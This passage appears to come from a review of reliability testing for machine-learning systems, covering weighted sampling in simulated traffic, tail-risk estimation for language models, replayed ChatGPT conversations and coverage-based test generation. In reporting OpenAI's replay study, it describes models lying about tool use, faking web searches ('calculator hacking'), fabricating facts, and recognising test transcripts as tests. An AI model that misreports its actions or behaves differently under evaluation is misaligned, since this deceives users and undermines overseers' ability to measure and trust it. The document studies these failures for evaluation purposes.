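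DeepEST and the two-stage method gave the worst estimates of accuracy. For one steering network, with the least suitable score, their typical errors were 3.2% and 4.2%, compared with 0.4% for the stratified method. Most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The stratified method was most often among the best three for measurement, while the proportional method best balanced measuring accuracy and finding failures. Uniform draws were among the best three for measurement in half of the rankings, so a tester who only wants to know the failure rate may gain little from a more elaborate method.

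The two-stage method had enormous errors in a few runs that used confidence as the score. (In two examples with surprise scores on MNIST, it did badly even without such outliers.) An invented case shows how relying on confidence can cause such errors. A model is 99.9% confident about 9,000 inputs and 50% confident about another 1,000. If the suspicion score is one minus the confidence, the confident inputs have a total score of 9 and the others 500. Only 1.8% of tests then go to the confident inputs, although they make up 90% of use, and each of those tests has a weight of about 51.

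Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of the confident inputs, which adds 0.9 percentage points to its failure probability. A run of 200 tests will include only three or four confident inputs. In about 27 runs out of 28, none of these fails and the estimate is 0.9 points too low. In the other run, a single failure raises the estimate by 25 points. The average over many runs is correct, but a tester who does only one run will probably underestimate the rate and see nothing wrong.

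Simple proportional sampling has the same weakness, but the two-stage method makes it worse by ignoring differences within a group, so a mistake made with slightly less confidence than the others in its group gets no extra chance of selection. In three cases, the two-stage method's error was smaller with 50 labels than with 800, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain one of these heavily weighted failures.

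Mixing in uniform draws, as DeepEST does, prevents weights this large. The estimate is still imprecise, because only about 40 of DeepEST's 200 tests are uniform draws, and those 40 have to represent nearly all the inputs that look safe.

### Rare crashes in simulated traffic

Researchers who test driverless cars face a more extreme version of the same problem, because crashes are so rare. They also need to test sequences of events, since a crash depends on what several vehicles do over several seconds. They too make dangerous events more common in tests and weight the results accordingly.

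In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) first built simulated motorway traffic from recordings of real drivers. Every second, each surrounding vehicle can change lane to the left or right or take one of 31 accelerations. The recordings give the probability of each action for the vehicle's current speed and distance from others.

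To find the dangerous moments, Feng and colleagues calculate the criticality of each possible manoeuvre:

criticality = probability of the manoeuvre × chance that it leads to a crash

This resembles multiplying a seed's density by its fragility, except that the first factor is a real probability estimated from records of use. The second factor depends on how the car under test will react. Because the car's design is usually secret, the researchers estimate its reaction with standard models of driving behaviour.

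At each critical moment, the simulator adjusts only the vehicle with the highest criticality. It draws that vehicle's manoeuvre from the natural distribution with probability ε, and otherwise in proportion to criticality. All other vehicles behave naturally.

For example, suppose a vehicle has a 0.001 probability of cutting in front of the car, and one cut-in in ten causes a crash. Suppose it also has a 0.01 probability of braking hard, which causes a crash one time in 500. The criticalities are 0.0001 for the cut-in and 0.00002 for hard braking, so five-sixths of the critical draws are cut-ins. If ε is 0.5, the simulated vehicle cuts in with probability 0.417 instead of 0.001, and the cut-in has a weight of 0.0024. Harmless driving at that moment has a weight of 2. The weight of a whole test is the product of the weights at all its critical moments.

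Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars over 400-metre stretches, changing less than 2% of the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. They ran tests until the 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% either side of the estimated crash rate. The first car needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer, and the second needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer.

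The second car crashed in 4.6% of the adjusted tests. In natural traffic, it crashed about once in 1.54 million miles, or once in six million tests, so the raw rate was nearly 300,000 times too high. After weighting, the rates of all five types of crash matched those in natural traffic to within the chosen precision.

A tester can expect to save many tests but can't plan around an exact figure, because the number saved varies from run to run. Over ten repetitions at each of three values of ε, the second car needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, well below the 23,200 of the main result.

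### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

Multiplying the weights together becomes a problem on long trips. At the rate of adjustment in the 2021 study, a 25-kilometre trip would contain about 100 critical moments. If the simulated vehicles happened to behave harmlessly at every one, and each moment had a weight of 2, the trip's weight would be about 10^30, and a crash on that trip would make the estimate useless.

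*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by training a neural network to set the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at each moment. When that probability is low, harmless driving at that moment has a weight close to 1. During training, the network receives a penalty for each crash that grows with the crash's weight, so it learns to produce heavily weighted crashes more often, which lowers their weights.

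Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) works poorly here because crashes are rare and most of the data contain no danger. Feng and colleagues discard the harmless moments and join the critical ones together, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

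On a two-lane motorway, an average of 91,000 tests of 400 metres with the trained traffic gave the same precision as 190 million tests in natural traffic. For 25-kilometre trips on a three-lane motorway, 1,800 tests were enough instead of 1.7 million, so the method still reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 940 on long trips. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million each in natural traffic.

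To check the weighting, the researchers ran 234 million natural tests and 3.15 million adjusted ones. Judging by the published rates, the natural tests produced about 37 crashes and the adjusted ones about 10,000. The weighted rates matched the natural ones, but the comparison is rough because the 37 natural crashes were divided among several types. For rarer types of crash, there is little independent evidence that the weighting gives the correct rate.

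One version of the method underestimated the crash rate even after weighting. In that version, the traffic learned from tests it had generated itself, rather than from tests generated by a fixed set of rules. It caused more crashes as training went on, so a tester who watched only the number of crashes would have thought it was improving. The estimate may have been too low because the traffic kept repeating the kinds of crashes it had learned to cause and rarely produced others. Weighting can correct the frequency of crashes that happen in the tests, but it cannot account for crashes that never happen in them.

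Other searches are not designed to measure a failure rate. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure, which shows engineers a plausible accident they can try to prevent. But the probability of that one sequence may be far below the total probability of failure. If the most likely crash has a probability of one in 10 million, and 1,000 other crashes each have a probability of one in 100 million, the others together are 100 times as likely as the first.

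### When the weights use the wrong profile

The numerator of every importance weight is the probability that the test scenario occurs in use, so an error in that probability biases the estimated failure rate. If cut-ins are half as frequent in the simulation as on real roads, the weighted rate of crashes they cause will be half the true rate. Running more tests will make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because they agree on average with the rates in simulated natural traffic, which may differ from those on real roads.

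The limits of both studies give reason to expect such differences. The 2021 traffic model used recordings from motorways in daylight and dry conditions. It also assumed that drivers choose their manoeuvres independently of one another in each second, although real drivers react when a neighbour starts to move over. The 2023 study added roundabouts and city streets, but it mainly covered road shape and the movement of other vehicles, two of the six kinds of condition in a standard description of driving scenes. It left out weather, for example.

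Feng and colleagues found that speeds and distances between vehicles in their simulated traffic were very similar to those in the recordings. But this comparison used about 20,000 kilometres (12,000 miles) of simulated driving, and the first of their two cars crashed only once in 513,000 miles. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is accurate in the unusual moments that lead to crashes.

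If better information about use becomes available, the tester can recalculate the weights without repeating the tests. In the example with 10,000 inputs, suppose the company learns that flagged inputs make up 3% of use instead of 1%. The same results then give a failure probability of 0.03 × 50% + 0.97 × 1%, or 2.47%.

Wiesbrock reweights old test results in the same way, but warns that this changes their statistical significance. In the example of 900 cats and 100 dogs, the reweighted accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 animals drawn at random. The weighted tests therefore estimate accuracy only about as precisely as 335 random ones would.

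The old tests must also include every class that has an appreciable probability in the new profile. If the new profile includes snow but none of the old tests took place in it, reweighting cannot show how the car performs in snow, and the tester has to run new tests.

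## Testing language models on the prompts people send

A company that runs a popular chatbot can draw test inputs directly from millions of recorded conversations, so it does not need a density to identify likely inputs. Testing around those inputs is harder than with pictures, because even a small change to a text can alter its meaning. Adding "not" to a question about medicines can reverse the right answer, while a paraphrase that shares hardly a word with the original leaves it unchanged. A tester therefore cannot search a ball around a real prompt and assume that every text in it has the same label. Often there is no single correct label, since a request for advice may have many acceptable replies.

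### One prompt, many answers

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply once may get a harmful one the next time. The failure probability then depends on both the prompt and the reply:

θ = Σ Q(x) p(x), summed over all prompts x

Q(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x, and p(x) is the probability that the model's reply to it fails. Suppose users send one prompt a million times a day, and the model fails on it once in 100,000 replies. A single user sends another prompt once a day, and the model fails on it nine times in ten. The first prompt causes about ten failures a day and the second about one. A test that asks for one reply to each prompt would almost certainly miss the problem with the first.

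Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured p(x) for 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test. When Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random and the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

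Another model graded the answers, and with so many answers, even rare grading mistakes could distort the results. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. The lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader makes this mistake less often than that, at least on that model's answers.

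Collecting 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, sampled from this altered model, and weighted the answers to correct for the change. With 1,000 of these samples, most estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The weights are exact because a language model assigns a known probability to every reply, but nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for the prompts.

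Angell and colleagues also found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing one wording is therefore a poor way to predict how a model will respond to other wordings of the same request.

### Weighting results by type of task

A tester who cannot give every prompt a probability can still estimate how often users ask for each type of task, much as Musa did for telephone calls. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, built a reliability estimate on such a profile. Their model, HIP-LLM, divides use into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python. The overall success rate is

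p = Σ W_i Σ Ω_ij s_ij

Here s_ij is the success rate in subdomain j of domain i, Ω_ij is that subdomain's share of the domain's use, and W_i is the domain's share of all use. The chance of n independent successes in a row is p^n.

The tester supplies the weights, the number of tasks tried and completed in each subdomain, and a prior belief about each domain. The prior has an expected success rate, μ, and a strength, ν, which counts as that many extra observations. With both held fixed, C successes in N tests give an expected success rate of

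(C + μν) / (N + ν)

The method is "imprecise" because the tester can give ranges for the prior. Suppose a tester expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, gives that expectation the weight of 30 to 100 observations, and then sees the model complete 6 of 10 tasks. The estimated success rate is between 75% and 87%, depending on the prior. After 600 successes in 1,000 tasks, the range narrows to 61% to 63%. The full model also treats μ and ν as uncertain and updates them with results from the whole domain, so tests of Python can inform an estimate for C++. It assumes that results in different domains are independent.

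Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions from school exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The table applies different weights to these scores, ignoring uncertainty about the scores themselves:

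| Share of RACE-H questions in use | GPT-4o, success rate | GPT-4o, ten successes in a row | Sonnet 4.5, success rate | Sonnet 4.5, ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

Users who mostly ask the first kind of question would see little difference between the two models, while those who mostly ask the second kind would see a large one. The paper's overall ranking of the four models is less trustworthy, because its table of scores gives Claude Haiku 3.5 the highest accuracy on RACE-H but its description of the fitted estimates puts the same model last.

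The weights in the main experiment also came from benchmark sizes, which gave reading 85% of use and coding 15%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say these weights are a substitute for a real profile. Even correct weights would not help if a benchmark's Python exercises were much easier or harder than the Python questions users ask.

In a simulated test where the true success rate was 58.6%, HIP-LLM gave central estimates from 57.4% to 58.2% when it had limited data and the correct profile. A simple model without the hierarchy gave 57.8%. The main benefit of HIP-LLM was its range, which shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. Its estimates were not clearly more accurate than the simple model's.

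The method also requires a definition of failure, which may be a matter of taste for an email or a poem. It assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, which is not true for an agent that works for hours on one project, because an early mistake can cause later ones.

### Replaying recorded conversations

OpenAI has tested a more direct use of its records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a new model in place of the old one. Their procedure has five steps:

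1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed grading procedure, and use its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

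The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main forecasts after the release but before they looked at the results from use. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
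|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.)

The forecast predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools. It also predicted a fall in calculator hacking, but that rate tripled, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

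Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, but their main statistical test did not support this prediction. The simulation was more useful when rates did change. Of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was for eight.

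To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model. Any difference from the rates in real use had to come from the simulated setting, not from outdated prompts. The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old conversations were therefore a fairly good profile for the next model, at least over a few months in which the product did not change radically.

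A sample of conversations may soon go out of date. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

Real prompts also help with the problem that a language model, unlike an image classifier, may recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at close to the rate for real ones.

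Replaying is hardest when the model acts as an agent, because its input then includes files, websites and the results of earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding work by OpenAI's staff, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. With these resources, a judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 11.6% without them.

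### What privacy leaves out of the profile

Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying information and published only totals. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect users but distort the profile. For example, people may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive subjects, and a model could fail on those subjects at a different rate.

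Outside researchers cannot see even the conversations that remain. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats published. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave more. Outsiders can therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common, but cannot estimate precisely how often they occur.

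### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even a replay of a million conversations will probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They could rule out only those occurring more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, and only if their automatic search found every kind that appeared at least ten times. At that rate, a misbehaviour would occur almost 29,000 times a day on a service that sends a billion replies daily.

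In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a small test. For each test prompt, they measured the chance of a bad reply, p(x), even if the model had never given one. They then used the riskiest prompts in the test to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger sample.

Their method converts each chance into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. For the prompt that ranks first among n, that share is about 1/n, so

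log(1/n) = aψ + b

The tester extends this line to the number of prompts expected in use. Along it, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds, and the forecast chance for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 1.7%. A small difference in the sample can change the forecast considerably. If the worst of 1,000 had been about a third as risky (one in 32,000), the forecast would have been only 0.3%.

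To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, imitating people who want instructions for making them. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

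Over all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computing than sampling whole replies. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce dangerous content in more than half of its replies.

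Jones and colleagues also used 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance of at least one bad reply among as many as 500,000, because many small chances can add up. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These forecasts all assume that the sample and later use come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. If one user in 50,000 writes in a language where the model's safeguards fail, a sample of 1,000 prompts will probably include none in that language, so its ten riskiest prompts won't reveal the failure. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when use changes. They suggest taking prompts from past use or a small trial release, which would base the forecast on a real profile instead of prompts generated by one model.

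### Why a successful search does not give a rate

Many safety testers look for any prompt that makes a model misbehave. Finding one proves that the failure is possible. Jones and colleagues point out that this search may also find failures too rare to occur in use, and miss others because the testers tried the wrong prompts.

Williams and colleagues found that hard prompts can be poor predictors of how often models produce forbidden content in use. OpenAI's set of hard prompts consists of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. Of 13 rates of forbidden content that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, this set correctly predicted the direction of change for seven, and replayed conversations did so for 12. Every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts for extremist content, although the rate of such content in use rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2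 and GPT-5.4.

A tester can calculate a rate from a search if they know how likely users are to send each prompt and how likely the search was to pick it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) showed this in a deliberately simple setting. Wu and Hilton drew each token (a word or part of a word) independently from one of eight artificial distributions, such as common English words or fragments of Python code. They estimated how often three very small language models would choose a particular token next. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

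Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events. The best methods used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the chosen token more likely, then used importance weights to correct for the bias this search introduced. Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against results from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event would appear only about four times in that sample, so the reference figures for the rarest tokens are also rough.

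They also tried a method that does not need to find a failure. It splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are also independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than the searches.

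Such methods could still be valuable where searching fails. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, a search over inputs often finds no example, so the estimate is zero. It also reports that extreme values in the internal activations tend to make the alternative estimate too high.

Neither approach carries over easily to a chatbot. Wu and Hilton could calculate their weights because they had invented the input distribution, but nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular paragraph. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing from recorded conversations, where every record has the same known weight, but then cannot test a prompt that nobody has sent. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick high-value data for safety evaluation. A tester who used it to choose conversations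 would have to weight the failures before calculating a failure rate.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests whether a program can produce transcripts of a given rare behaviour in roughly the proportions in which the model would produce them. Such transcripts would show developers what a failure usually looks like, not just the strangest example a search can find. No earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. Because the baseline needs genuine examples, it is least practical for the rarest failures.

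## The case for testing unlikely inputs

A tester who follows the operational profile spends little effort on failures that users almost never encounter. This is a mistake if one of those failures would be disastrous, if the profile is wrong, or if an attacker is looking for them. Following the profile also stops working once a system is so reliable that random tests hardly ever fail.

### Rare failures that cost more

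Suppose users hit one failure region once in 1,000 inputs, at a cost of 1 each time, and another once in a million, at a cost of 10,000. If c is the cost of a failure in a region, the expected harm per input is

expected harm = Σ q_i c_i, summed over all regions

The rare region contributes ten times as much harm as the common one (0.01 versus 0.001). Yet 2,000 random draws from the profile have an 86% chance of hitting the common region and only a 0.2% chance of hitting the rare one.

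Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it fails often but always shuts down harmlessly. Reliability and safety are the same only when every failure is catastrophic.

One reply is to keep the operational profile and weight it by the cost of failure. Suppose 99% of payment slips are for £20 and 1% are for £5,000, and misreading a slip costs the whole amount. The average slip is worth £69.80, of which the large slips account for £50. If the tester draws slips in proportion to frequency times amount, 72% of the tests will use large slips. Multiplying the share of tests that fail by £69.80 then gives an estimate of the expected loss per slip. If two tests in 200 fail, the estimate is 70p.

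This works only if the tester can tell from an input how much harm a failure would do. For a driverless car, the harm depends on what the car does wrong and who is nearby. Calculating a separate failure probability for serious failures, as Frankl and colleagues suggest, avoids this problem but doesn't make such failures easier to find. To find them, the tester has to divide up the tests by each region's failure rate multiplied by the harm a failure there would do, instead of by failure rate alone. In the example above, the rare region should then get the higher detection rate.

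The tester also needs at least a rough estimate of the rare region's failure rate. If one in a million might really be one in 10 million, the two regions could be equally harmful.

### When the profile is wrong

An error in the profile can undermine a reliability claim however many tests support it. The usual measure of the error is the total variation distance, δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two profiles give to any set of inputs. The failing inputs, F, are one such set, so

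|θ_use − θ_test| = |Q_use(F) − Q_test(F)|

≤ the largest difference for any set of inputs = δ

Suppose tests show a failure probability of 0.0001, but the profile may be wrong by δ = 0.01. The failure probability in use could be as high as 0.0101, about a hundred times the tested figure. This would happen if 1% of customers used a form that was missing from the tester's records and the digit reader failed on it every time.

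The bound is pessimistic, because it assumes that the model fails on all the inputs whose frequency the tester underestimated. Testing those inputs can rule this out. If the tester divides the inputs into categories and measures the failure rate in each, a change in how common the categories are can alter the failure probability by at most

δ × (highest category failure rate − lowest category failure rate)

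If no category fails more than once in 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.01 in the profile raises a claimed failure rate of 0.0001 to at most 0.00011. This is a good reason to test rare categories more often than users send them. However, each category needs its own run of about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the calculation holds only if the inputs within each category stay the same.

Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) also rely on dividing the inputs into groups in *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*. They developed a two-stage Bayesian method for web services whose profile in use differs from the one in testing or keeps changing. The method updates prior beliefs with test results. They demonstrated it on constructed examples and real web services.

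More recent work on language models deals with only part of this problem. The method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allows for uncertain prior beliefs but not for uncertain shares of use, so a tester who is unsure of those shares has to repeat the calculation with other plausible values.

Categories do not cover inputs that nobody thought to include. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) argues that adequate testing may need some inputs from outside the known distribution, because inputs in use may differ from those in training and testing.

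### Attackers choose their inputs

An input's past frequency is a poor guide to whether an attacker will use it. If a fraudster discovers that the digit reader misreads a 1 with a particular hook as a 7, that hook may go from appearing on one slip in a million to appearing on every slip the fraudster sends, and others may copy it.

The value of a repair also depends on whether the model faces attackers. With ordinary users, halving the failure probability halves the number of failures. An attacker who loses one way of causing a failure can look for another, so a repair helps only if it increases the effort needed to find one. Removing half of the failure regions may achieve nothing if the rest are just as easy to find.

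Logs of past attacks can show which methods are popular, but attackers will change their methods once those stop working. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make the usual distinction between security, which needs an explicit description of the attacker, and reliability, which can be studied with ordinary users in mind. A developer who needs both should therefore test for them separately. Searching for adversarial examples without using the operational profile is an inefficient way to improve reliability, but it imitates an attacker reasonably well if it allows the changes a real attacker could make.

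### When random tests stop failing

Suppose a system has 1,000 failure regions and users hit each one once in a billion inputs. Its failure probability is then one in a million. A tester who draws 100,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If a failure occurs, repairing its cause removes only a thousandth of the failure probability.

Measuring the reliability of such a system is also hard. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million inputs takes about three million tests without a failure. Popov examines the same kind of evidence for driverless cars, which some developers try to prove safe by driving them on public roads. A target of one catastrophic failure per 100 million miles would require about 300 million miles without such a failure.

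Weighted sampling can greatly reduce these numbers, as Feng and colleagues showed with simulated traffic. But they had an estimate of how likely each manoeuvre was and a good idea of which ones were dangerous. A tester without that knowledge can try to cover the unlikely inputs systematically.

### Covering combinations of features

A model may handle thick digits and slanted digits well but fail on digits that are both. Testing every combination of features is usually impossible. For example, ten features with five possible values each have 9,765,625 combinations. Combinatorial testing instead includes every combination of two or three values in at least one test. This takes far fewer tests because each test covers many such combinations.

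To use this idea on pictures, a tester needs a list of features. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, take them from the latent space of a variational autoencoder. Their method measures how thoroughly a set of tests covers that space:

1. Discard pictures that look unlike the training data.
2. Encode each remaining picture and ignore any latent dimension that hardly varies from picture to picture.
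3. Discard codes that are unusually near to or far from the centre of the latent space. The tester chooses how much of the distribution to keep, called the target density.
4. Divide each dimension into intervals of equal probability, usually 20.
5. Count the combinations of three intervals that appear in the tests, and divide by the number that could appear.

In a small example that counts single intervals instead of combinations of three, the method discards an all-black picture and keeps three pictures of simple shapes. Their codes have five useful dimensions, each divided into four intervals, so there are 20 intervals to cover. The three pictures cover 11 of them, or 55%, and two well-chosen pictures would cover the other nine.

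Dola, Dwyer and Soffa tested whether the score reflects variety, using artificial pictures with known shapes, sizes, angles and positions. In 585 of 750 comparisons, adding pictures with a new feature value raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many pictures without one. The main exception was angle, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

The evidence that tests with higher coverage find more failures is much weaker. Coverage and the number of failures had a correlation of at least 0.99, but each test set contained the previous set plus new tests. Neither coverage nor the number of failures could fall as the sets grew, so almost any way of adding tests would have produced a high correlation.

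A low score also means little by itself. MNIST's 10,000 test pictures covered 59% of the combinations in a latent space with six dimensions. Even 10,000 random codes from a perfectly fitted space would cover only about 71%, because each set of three dimensions has 8,000 combinations and the codes would repeat some and miss others.

Dola and colleagues suggest a target density of 0.95 for a non-critical system and 0.99999 for a critical one. With a target of 0.95, the model could still fail on every input in the remaining 5%. Even a target of 0.99999 leaves out one input in 100,000, so full coverage could not support a claim that the model fails on at most one input in a million.

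### Generating rare combinations

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, turned this measure into a test generator that can aim at rare inputs. It selects them by the probability of a whole range of distances from the centre of the latent space, so codes very close to the centre count as rare too. The generator works as follows:

1. Divide each latent dimension into 20 intervals of equal probability.
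2. Choose how rare the inputs should be, and calculate the corresponding range of distances from the centre.
3. Build a table in which each row assigns one interval to every dimension. Add rows until every combination of three intervals that is possible within the chosen range appears at least once.
4. Draw a random code from the intervals in each row. If its distance from the centre is outside the range, use a constraint solver to find a code in the same intervals that is inside it.
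5. Decode the codes into pictures.
6. For more tests, shuffle the columns of the table and draw again. The shuffled table still covers every combination.

The MNIST autoencoder has nine useful dimensions. There are 512 billion ways to combine one interval from each dimension, but only 672,000 ways to combine intervals from three dimensions. Each picture covers 84 of these three-way combinations, so covering them all takes at least 8,000 pictures. The generator needed 14,658 pictures for the most typical 99% of the distribution. A tester can reuse the table for any other autoencoder with the same number of dimensions.

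Dola and colleagues generated pictures at several levels of rarity and gave them to two networks trained for the same task. They counted a failure when two classifiers gave different labels. For two tasks with numerical answers, judging an aircraft's heading from pictures of a runway and choosing a steering angle on a simulated road, the two answers had to point in opposite directions and differ by more than 5% of the range. These are the shares of tests that failed:

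| Task | Most typical 99% | Next 0.99% | Next 0.0099% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 11.3% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 25.6% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Runway heading | 12.9% | 16.3% | 17.0% |
| Steering angle | 6.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

Rare pictures caused many more disagreements on MNIST, somewhat more on three other tasks and no more on steering. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that the generator targets rare inputs rather than a model's weaknesses, and may miss those weaknesses. The steering result supports this objection, but the MNIST result suggests that looking for rare inputs can sometimes help find weaknesses.

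Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes that matter. On real pictures with one right answer, two classifiers can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. For the two MNIST networks, that limit is 2.4% on real test pictures, yet they disagreed on 5.2% of generated pictures, even among the most typical ones. On Fashion-MNIST the limit is 14.2% and the networks disagreed on 24.4%, and on SVHN the figures are 8.3% and 18.6%. The generated pictures must be harder than real ones, and some may be too unclear to have a right answer. This problem could be worse for rare pictures. Dola and colleagues expect codes too far from the centre to produce pictures unlike the training data, and they haven't yet worked out how far is too far.

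Even if every disagreement were a real failure, the rare ones would contribute little to the failure probability. On MNIST, the rarest group fails almost four times as often as the typical one but is only one ten-thousandth as likely. If probabilities in the latent space matched those in use, the typical group would cause about 2,700 times as many failures. The rare group would deserve equal attention only if each of its failures did about 2,700 times as much harm, or if such pictures were far more common in use than in the training data.

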